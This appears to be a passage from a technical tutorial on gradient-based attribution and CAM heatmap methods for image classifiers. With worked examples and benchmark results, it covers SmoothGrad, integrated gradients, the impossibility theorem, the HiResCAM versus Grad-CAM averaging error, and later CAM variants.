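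*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found the same effect in Inception, an ImageNet classifier. It scaled photographs down towards black and recorded the output at each brightness. For most images, the output had levelled off by a fifth of the original brightness. Softmax was not the only cause, because the score before softmax also levelled off.

Gradient times input can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that outputs $x - 10$ when $x$ is above 10 and zero otherwise. The input's contribution rises from 0 at $x = 9.99$ to 10.01 at $x = 10.01$, although the output rises by only 0.01.

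### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise added:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\big(x + \varepsilon_j\big), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

If one pixel's gradient is 3, −2, 2 and −3 in four copies and another's is 0.8, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9, their averages are 0 and 1. The second pixel is therefore brighter in the SmoothGrad map, although the first would be brighter in a map of any single copy. The average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the score, so the map shows the score's sensitivity across similar images.

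Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They judged the maps by eye on 200 random images and found them more coherent than plain gradient maps, especially for objects on a uniform background. Training the network on noisy images made the maps even cleaner. They cautiously suggested that the reason might be that noise affects some textures more than others.

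The noise that SmoothGrad adds can push pixels outside the valid range. With values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.15$, a pixel at 0.95 exceeds 1 in about 37% of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these invalid images as a source of further noise in nearly every SmoothGrad map and proposes adapting the added noise to each pixel's range.

SmoothGrad does little to correct for saturation. In the example above, the gradient stays at zero until the two inputs fall by a total of 1. With 20% noise, they fall that far in about one copy in 5,000, so the map stays almost blank.

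### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by including images where the score is still rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any object, usually a black one. They average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image and multiply by the difference between the two:

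$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For the saturated score with a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient is (1, 1) until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where the inputs add up to 1, and (0, 0) after that, so it averages 0.5 for each input. Multiplying by the difference from the baseline, which is 1 for each input, gives (0.5, 0.5), which sums to the score of 1.

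Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any baseline, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. In practice, the method approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and comparing the attributions' total with the score difference shows how accurate the approximation is. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference. Each step needs its own backward pass, so a map takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

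Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also uses a baseline but needs only one backward pass. At each ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the baseline. In this example it also gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different values for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same values because it depends only on the function's gradients.

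#### What the baseline changes

The same image and the same score can give quite different attributions if the baseline changes:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Integrated gradients at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.17, 0.33) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With the baseline (1, 0), the inputs already add up to 1 at the start of the line, so the gradient is zero the whole way. All three rows are correct. They differ because each row divides up the rise in the score from its own baseline.

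The attributions also depend on the path. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 before changing $x_2$ would give attributions of (1, 0), which are also complete. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. That rules out (1, 0) here, but it does not help with the choice of baseline.

A black baseline hides dark objects because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero at every black pixel. Multiplying by the input hides a black ball for the same reason. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), the map for a correctly classified killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. Suppose a score responds to darkness at one pixel, $S = 2(1 - x)$, and the pixel is black, so the score is 2. A black baseline gives the pixel an attribution of 0, while a white baseline gives it 2. The attribution of 0 still passes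 the completeness check, because the black baseline also has a score of 2 and the difference in score is zero.

Any single colour has the same blind spot for pixels of that colour. The 2020 article compares several alternatives:

- The image that differs most from the original at every pixel has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so doesn't represent absence.
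- A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, because smooth areas look much the same before and after blurring.
- Random noise will match some of the pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this, but somebody still has to choose the kind of noise.

### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients avoids one failure of the plain gradient, and its completeness makes it look more trustworthy. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether we can use its values to answer simple questions about a network, such as whether the score would rise if a given pixel became brighter, or whether the score depends at all on the pixels of a watermark.

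Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory, satisfy both conditions. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The pixel can vary within a small range around its actual value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside that range.
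- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose someone sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the score inside the range, such as whether it rises or falls with brightness. By the theorem, no decision rule can guarantee a true positive rate higher than its worst-case false positive rate, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

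The proof depends on behaviour far from the image. For example, suppose a score depends on one pixel, which has the value 0.6, and the baseline is 0. One network computes $S = x$. In a second network, the score rises from 0 to 0.8 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls with a slope of −1. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at the actual value, so every complete method gives the pixel 0.6 in both networks. But brightening the pixel a little raises the first score and lowers the second. In general, the score far from the image can be changed to produce any attribution while its behaviour near the image stays the same.

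Integrated gradients correctly attributes a rise of 0.6 from the baseline to the pixel in both networks. But the theorem shows that we cannot infer from a positive attribution that brightening the pixel would help, or from an attribution of zero that the network ignores it. Completeness and linearity are compatible, and the theorem concerns what can be inferred from methods that have both. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

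The theorem is also a worst-case result, so trained networks might be easier to interpret than it suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, but so did the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which the theorem does not cover. On some tabular datasets, such as measurements of wines, the gradient methods did much better. The image test is demanding because a single pixel rarely has much effect on a photograph's class, and few people read a heatmap one pixel at a time.

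Most attribution methods correctly describe the behaviour of a linear model. For a sufficiently small change to one pixel, the plain gradient reliably separates pixels that affect the score from pixels that don't, while integrated gradients is not guaranteed to do so. Another option is to skip attribution, change the pixels and run the network again. If the score cannot change faster than the pixel does, five random trials within a range of 5% have a 92% chance of detecting a pixel that can change the score by 1%. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of pixels that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for at least a 90% chance of detection.

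*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so a pixel that is bright in one network's map may be dark in the map of an equally accurate one.

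### Comparisons on current networks

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares eleven methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. The scores include insertion and deletion, which add or remove pixels in the map's order of importance and track the network's output. The table shows each method's average rank over six measures on ImageNet (1 is best) for a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer (ViT) and the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

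| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 9.50 | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.83 | 8.67 | 8.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.67 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |

Guided backpropagation has the best average rank of all eleven methods on ResNet-50, even though there is evidence that it partly redraws the image. This may be because outlines often lie on the object and none of the six measures tests whether the map changes with the class. On ViT and CLIP, its insertion and deletion scores are identical to those of the plain gradient, probably because these transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so the modified backward rule for ReLU never applies.

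The measures also rank the methods differently. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scores better than integrated gradients on insertion (0.564 against 0.320, where higher is better) but worse on deletion (0.083 against 0.055, where lower is better). It also comes last on all three networks for stability under small changes to the image, which is surprising for a method designed to average out instability. This is possibly because the benchmark used only 25 noisy copies, which leaves some randomness in each map.

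Newer variants of integrated gradients have not settled which method is best. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the network to reduce noise. It has the best deletion score on both ResNet-50 and ViT, but its average rank is only 6.33 on ResNet-50 and 4.33 on ViT. The order changes again on the medical images, where SmoothGrad ranks first on retinal scans with ResNet-50 and the plain gradient ranks first on tissue slides.

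Because the rankings are so unstable, it makes more sense to choose a method based on the question being asked. SmoothGrad suits questions about small changes to the image, and integrated gradients suits questions about how the score rose from a stated baseline. Combining the two gives good results on all three ImageNet networks, but the map then depends on both the noise level and the baseline. If an object may be dark, computing the map from both a black and a white baseline is an easy precaution, because no pixel can match both.

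## Errors from averaging gradients, and later CAM methods

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by a single number, the gradient of the chosen class's score averaged over all the map's cells. If later layers treat the cells differently, averaging loses those differences, and the heatmap can mark places that had no effect on the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) described this error and proposed HiResCAM, which omits the averaging. Most other CAM methods set the weights differently but still use one per map, so the error remains.

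### A worked example of the averaging error

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces a single feature map $A$ with 2 × 2 cells, and a linear layer with weights $W$ turns it into the class score:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = 2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 0 = 6$$

The whole score of 6 comes from the upper left cell. The lower right cell is just as active, but its weight is zero, so its value doesn't affect the score.

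The gradient of the score with respect to the feature map is $W$. Grad-CAM averages its four entries, which gives 0.75, and multiplies the whole map by that number. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = 0.75\,A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{HiResCAM}} = W \odot A = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication cell by cell. In the Grad-CAM picture, the corner the model used and the one it didn't are equally bright because Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by a single weight. That weight can strengthen, weaken or invert the map, but it can't change the pattern inside it. With several feature maps, HiResCAM multiplies each one by its gradient cell by cell and then adds up the results.

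### When HiResCAM is exact

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks exactly the locations that raise the class score, on two conditions: the feature maps come from the last convolutional layer, and a single fully connected layer follows it. The score is then a sum over all feature maps $k$ and cells $(i,j)$ plus a constant:

$$S_c = \sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} W_{k,ij}\, A_{k,ij} + b_c$$

The gradient at each cell equals that cell's weight, so the HiResCAM value at a location is that location's part of this sum. The values add up to the score minus the constant $b_c$. They are contributions in the sense used earlier, with all-zero feature maps as the reference.

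Many networks place global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its average value, between the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant, and CAM uses the same weights to add up the feature maps. All cells of a feature map have the same gradient in such a network, so averaging the gradients loses no information, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. For their experiments, they needed versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling so that the methods' results could differ.

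The guarantee doesn't hold when other layers come between the feature maps and the score. This happens in VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, and when Grad-CAM users choose an earlier convolutional layer, as they sometimes do. The product of gradient and activation is then only a first-order estimate, which fails when the score has saturated, as gradient times input does at the pixels.

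Part of the guarantee holds in any network. A cell that cannot affect the score has a gradient of zero, so HiResCAM leaves it blank. But without the full guarantee, a blank cell may still have been used, and a bright cell's value may not be its exact share of the score.

#### How much the maps differ in practice

Draelos and Carin trained their two modified networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and measured the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the cells. For Grad-CAM on the DenseNet version, the average distance ranged from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes. For HiResCAM it was necessarily zero, because in these networks the HiResCAM map is identical to the true contributions. The Grad-CAM distances show that the error occurs in trained networks for every class.

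Crowd workers then compared the two maps for 250 image-class pairs, with five workers per pair. They judged the Grad-CAM map larger for most classes. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM map larger and 14% the HiResCAM map. For potted plants, 22% called the Grad-CAM map larger and 68% the HiResCAM map, so averaging doesn't always enlarge a map.

Grad-CAM also matched the objects' outlines slightly better, with a mean overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet version. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging gradients spreads the highlighted area beyond the part of the object that the network used. This makes Grad-CAM more useful for finding whole objects but less reliable as an explanation of the prediction.

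The difference can matter in medicine. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which a network had detected lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps covered the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might conclude that the network had used the wrong organ. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

### A network with no access to the bottom of the image

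Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for the error using networks built so that part of the image could not affect the output. Any highlighting in that part is certainly wrong, and researchers can rarely be sure of this with an ordinary network.

#### The theorem

Their theorem concerns a small network with random weights. A convolutional layer with $V$ filters and a ReLU produces $V$ feature maps of $h \times w$ cells. Max pooling shrinks them to $h' \times w'$, and a linear layer computes the score. All the linear weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.

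If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell $(i,j)$ has a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image under the filter at that cell, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is positive for every patch that is not completely black, including patches in the lower half. It grows with the patch's brightness and roughly with the square root of the number of filters.

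The expected value is positive because of the final ReLU. Each feature map's Grad-CAM weight is an average of random linear weights from the upper half, which are unrelated to the content of the lower half. Before the ReLU, the weighted sum at an unused cell is therefore as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, which makes the average positive. So the theorem shows that Grad-CAM fails to suppress unused cells, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM favours them.

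The result applies only to networks at initialisation with one convolutional and one linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research in which some networks stay close to their initial state during training, but they treat the behaviour of trained networks as an empirical question.

#### The trained network

For the experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16. They removed the last max pooling step, which left final feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, and fixed the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero. Each cell in the top five rows depends on a large area of the image, so the top 170 rows of pixels could still affect the output, but the bottom 54 rows, 24% of the image, could not. They call these bottom rows the dead zone.

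After training on ImageNet, the masked network's top five answers included the correct class for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its first answer was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5% without the mask. The drop in accuracy is small, probably because the objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then built two datasets of 100 images each, one image for each of 100 animal classes. In both, one animal is in the upper part of the image and another of the same class is mostly in the dead zone:

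- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet validation image to the bottom 54 rows of another.
- STACK-GEN consists of images that the generator DALL·E 3 made from prompts for one animal stacked on top of another, cropped to put the lower animal in the dead zone. These have no visible seam.

For each heatmap $\Lambda$, enlarged to the size of the image, they calculated how much of it lay in the dead zone:

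$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of $\mu$, multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
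| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

The measure uses squares, so its scores are not percentages of the highlighting. A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's summed squares lie in the dead zone. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49.1, the square root of the dead zone's share of the image. Grad-CAM's error is therefore moderate on average, although it varies a lot between images. Eigen-CAM does no better than a uniform map.

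HiResCAM scores zero because the masked cells have a gradient of zero, even though this network has several fully connected layers and so falls outside the proof by Draelos and Carin. But HiResCAM's maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, far more than the dead zone. Pixels in the blank area but outside the dead zone could affect the score through cells higher up, so a map can divide the score correctly among the cells and still misplace it on the photograph.

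The experiment is an extreme case because few networks have weights of exactly zero for whole regions, and an animal of the predicted class in the zero-weight region can strongly activate the feature maps there. The error can't occur at the last layer of a network with global average pooling. The results apply most directly to networks like VGG-16, whose fully connected layers can treat each location differently.

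### One formula for the later methods

Nearly all CAM methods compute a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by a ReLU:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

The methods differ in how they set $\alpha_k$. In the table, $G_k$ is the gradient of the class score $S$ with respect to feature map $A_k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, and the sums run over those cells. $\alpha_k$ is a single number in every method except HiResCAM and LayerCAM, where it is a grid that multiplies the map cell by cell.

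| Method | Weight $\alpha_k$ | Computation per heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum G_k$ | one forward and one backward pass |
| HiResCAM | $G_k$ | the same |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(G_k)$ | the same |
| Grad-CAM++ | about $\frac{1}{2}\sum \mathrm{ReLU}(G_k)$ | the same |
| XGrad-CAM | $\sum G_k A_k \,/\, \sum A_k$ | the same |
| Ablation-CAM | relative fall in $S$ without map $k$ | one partial forward pass per map |
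| Score-CAM | softmax of the scores of masked images | one forward pass per map |
| Opti-CAM | values that maximise a masked image's score | repeated forward and backward passes |
| Eigen-CAM | first principal component | one forward pass and a matrix decomposition |
| Finer-CAM | $\alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$ for a similar class $d$ | about the same as the underlying method |

The differences are visible when the earlier example has a second feature map, with the value 1 in the upper right cell and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the score with respect to this map is 4 in that cell and −4 in the other three. The new map raises the score from 6 to 10.

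| Method | Weights of the two maps | Upper left | Upper right | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM, LayerCAM | a grid for each map | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 and −2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 0.75 and 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.5 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Eigen-CAM, without centring | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

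Grad-CAM misses the upper right cell because the negative gradients at inactive cells outweigh the positive gradient at the active one. The other single-weight methods differ on that cell, but all make the unused lower right corner as bright as the upper left.

### Other ways to combine the gradients

#### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted heatmaps to cover every object of a class in an image. They replaced the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, and derived each cell's weight from second and third derivatives of the score. They assumed that the score is an exponential function, which reduces these derivatives to powers of the ordinary gradient, so the method needs no extra backward pass.

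Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the elaborate weights make little difference. The formula in common implementations simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2 + g\sum A_k}$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the cell. In one image that they examined with VGG-16, most values of the second term lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so the cell weights were between about 0.48 and 0.53. Weights near one half were also typical across 10,000 photographs. A constant factor disappears when the map is rescaled, which leaves Grad-CAM with its negative gradients removed.

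In a few cases the denominator is close to zero and the weight becomes enormous. Lerma and Lucas recorded extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000. They also found errors in the derivation. It has only one equation per class for many unknown weights, so there are infinitely many solutions, and it treats the weights as constants although they depend on the feature maps. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and getting $\alpha = 2x$.

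To compare the maps, they multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class. With maps computed from class scores, this probability was on average 1.24 times as high for Grad-CAM++ as for Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high for Grad-CAM with positive gradients only. With maps computed from probabilities, the factors were 1.27 and 1.25. Dropping the negative gradients accounts for about two thirds of the improvement with class scores and almost all of it with probabilities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had themselves found that Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM when they kept the negative gradients.

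Dropping negative gradients slightly changes what the weights measure. A Grad-CAM weight reflects the net effect of strengthening a feature everywhere in the image, while a weight from positive gradients reflects only the places where strengthening the feature would raise the class score. No feature map can then have a negative weight, so more maps add to the highlighted area. This probably explains why Grad-CAM++ covers more objects and scores higher than Grad-CAM in the dead zone.

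#### LayerCAM

LayerCAM also uses only positive gradients, but it multiplies each one by the feature map's value in the same cell. Eshghi and colleagues explain that this lets it collect detail from shallower layers, whose grids are finer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but its weights at the masked cells would be zero, so it would leave them blank, as HiResCAM does.

HiResCAM and LayerCAM give different values where some feature maps raise the class score and others lower it. If one map contributes 5 at a location and another contributes −4, HiResCAM gives the location 1 and LayerCAM gives it 5. LayerCAM therefore shows the evidence for a class without subtracting the evidence against it, and its values don't add up to the class score.

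#### XGrad-CAM

In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) started from two requirements. Conservation, also called completeness, requires the heatmap's values to add up to the class score. Sensitivity requires the total given to a feature map to equal the fall in the score when that map is removed. Their method, XGrad-CAM, averages the gradient with the activations as weights, which brings it closer to meeting both requirements than Grad-CAM. In their published code, this averaging takes two lines instead of Grad-CAM's one.

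In the two-map example, the XGrad-CAM values add up to the score of 10, and each map receives the correct total, 6 for the first and 4 for the second. But the 6 is split evenly between two cells, one of which contributed nothing. Conservation therefore does not prevent the averaging error. XGrad-CAM weights each map by an estimate of its contribution instead of its average sensitivity, but the division within each map is still wrong.

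#### Weights adapted to each image

Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, introduced ADAPT-CAM, whose settings come from statistics of the image being explained instead of fixed constants. The method first computes a coefficient for each feature map:

$$\left(\frac{E_k}{E_k + \lambda Q_k}\right)^{p}$$

$E_k$ is the sum of the map's squared gradients. $Q_k$ measures how quickly those gradients change, and it requires one extra backward pass. The coefficient is low for maps whose gradients are unstable. ADAPT-CAM multiplies this coefficient by the positive gradient and the local contrast at each cell. It then sums the products over each map and ranks the maps by their totals. It finds the rank $K$ at which further maps start to add little, and multiplies the total of the map at rank $r$ by $\exp(-(r-1)/K)$. If $K$ is 10, the eleventh map keeps 37% of its total.

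Sahar and colleagues used heatmaps to mask 500 ImageNet photographs and measured how much ResNet-50's probability for the predicted class fell. The average drop was 19.1% with ADAPT-CAM and 41.2% with Grad-CAM++, the next best method. When they added pixels in each map's order of importance, ADAPT-CAM scored 0.530, barely ahead of Score-CAM at 0.523. This second test depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so ADAPT-CAM's large lead in the first may come mostly from broader or brighter maps.

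Some caution is also needed with the baseline results. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM must give the same map on ResNet-50 if both use the feature maps directly before the pooling step, but Sahar and colleagues report average drops of 54.1% for Grad-CAM and 64.9% for XGrad-CAM. They may have taken the maps from before the last ReLU, or the implementations may have differed in some other way.

ADAPT-CAM uses information from individual cells to choose its weights, but it assigns only one weight to each map. It can select better maps and produce a cleaner heatmap, but it cannot separate used from unused cells within a map.

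### Weights from running the network again

#### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, objected to gradients because they can vanish and because a large gradient doesn't always go with a large effect. In their example, they showed the network only the area highlighted by each of three feature maps. The map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, which covered an animal's head, raised the class score least.

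Score-CAM turns such a test into the weight itself:

1. Enlarge feature map $k$ to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by it, which darkens everything outside the map's active area.
3. Run the network on the masked image and record the score of the chosen class.
4. After doing this for every map, apply softmax to the scores to get the weights.

The formal definition subtracts the score of a baseline image, usually a black one, from each map's score, so the baseline cancels in the softmax. The softmax also exaggerates differences between scores. If three masked images score 2, 4 and 9, the third map gets more than 99% of the weight. Since every weight is positive, no feature can count against the class.

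Score-CAM needs one extra forward pass for each of the 512 feature maps of a standard VGG-16, although the passes can run in batches. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 31.5% when only the highlighted half of the image remained, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favours Score-CAM, because the method chooses its weights in much the same way, by masking the image and checking the score.

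Score-CAM avoids gradients by weighting each feature map according to how strongly the network recognises the class when it receives only the area that the map covers. Each map still gets a single weight, so in the dead-zone experiment, a map that covered both animals could get a high weight because of the upper one, and the heatmap would then mark the lower one too.

#### Ablation-CAM

Ablation-CAM works in the opposite direction. It sets one feature map at a time to zero and records the new score $S_{-k}$:

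$$\alpha_k = \frac{S - S_{-k}}{S}$$

Only the layers after the feature maps have to run again, so each pass takes less computation than in Score-CAM. The weight is the fraction by which the score would fall without the feature. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that the map's values can also be replaced with their average instead of zero, which can give different weights.

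Removing one map at a time, like removing one pixel at a time, misses features that can substitute for each other. Dividing by the class score $S$ also gives weights the wrong sign when the score is negative, as it may be for an unlikely class. If removing a map lowers the score from −2 to −3, the map supported the class, but the formula gives it a weight of −0.5. Dividing by the absolute value of the score would avoid this.

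Ablation-CAM also differs from CAM on networks with global average pooling, where CAM is exact. In these networks, removing a feature map lowers the class score by the map's class weight times its average activation. Ablation-CAM weights the map by this drop, then multiplies by the activations again to make the heatmap, so strongly active maps count for too much.

*Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (Rafati, Hoseyni and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmaps from several CAM methods with experts' outlines of bleeding on CT scans. Ablation-CAM matched the outlines best, with an overlap score (Dice) of about 0.57 out of 1, while HiResCAM did best when the comparison used bounding boxes. These scores measure how well the heatmaps located the bleeding, not what the classifier used.

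#### Opti-CAM

*Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) searches for the best feature-map weights for each image. It combines the feature maps using trial weights, enlarges and rescales the result, and multiplies the image by it. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights to increase the class score of the masked image. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one.

The resulting heatmap is the combination of feature maps that works best as a mask for keeping the class recognisable. Finding this mask is different from explaining how the model produced the original score, and the masked image may even score higher than the original. The optimisation also doesn't favour darkening areas that don't affect the score, which may be why Opti-CAM did worse in the dead zone than every method except Eigen-CAM.

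### Eigen-CAM and Finer-CAM

#### Eigen-CAM

*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses no class score. It computes the first principal component of the feature maps, the single pattern that accounts for most of their variation, and draws it as the heatmap. In the two-map example, the heatmap is the first map, because its values are larger.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present it as an advantage that errors in the fully connected layers don't affect Eigen-CAM's map. If the network misclassifies a cat as a dog, Eigen-CAM can still outline the animal. But because the map doesn't depend on those layers, it is identical for every class and cannot explain why the network chose one of them. The map shows where the strongest pattern in the feature maps lies, which can help locate a prominent object, but it should not be labelled with a class.

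#### Finer-CAM

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the output being explained. Its example is the blue grosbeak, which resembles the grandala, also a blue bird, but has different wings. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species are nearly identical because the blue body raises both scores.

Finer-CAM explains the difference between the score of the chosen class $c$ and that of a similar class $d$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison:

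$$S_c - \gamma S_d, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \alpha_k = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

Suppose a feature map for blue bodies has a weight of 3 for both species, and one for wings has a weight of 2 for the grosbeak and −1 for the grandala. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the body's weight falls to 1.2 and the wing's rises to 2.6. The comparison uses only the network's score for the grandala class, so it doesn't require a photograph of a grandala. Subtracting one finished heatmap from another would give a different result, because each has already lost its negative values.

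By default, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes. The resulting map partly explains why the class scored highly and partly why it scored higher than its rivals. This value of $\gamma$ also removes only 60% of any term that all class scores share. With $\gamma = 1$, the shared term cancels completely and the map explains only why the class scored higher than its rivals.

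The Finer-CAM paper tests the method by covering the 5% of pixels that each map ranks highest and measuring how much more the probability of the chosen class falls than that of the most similar class. On photographs of 525 bird species, this difference rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The ordinary deletion score, which follows only the chosen class, was almost the same for both (0.079 and 0.076). The gain is modest and appears on the measure that, like Finer-CAM itself, compares the chosen class with a similar one.

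The same comparison works for text prompts in CLIP. Grad-CAM produced only a weak response to the prompt "red epaulets" on a photograph of a bird. When Zhang and colleagues contrasted that prompt with "bird", the map was concentrated on the red shoulder patches.

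## Attention weights drawn as heatmaps

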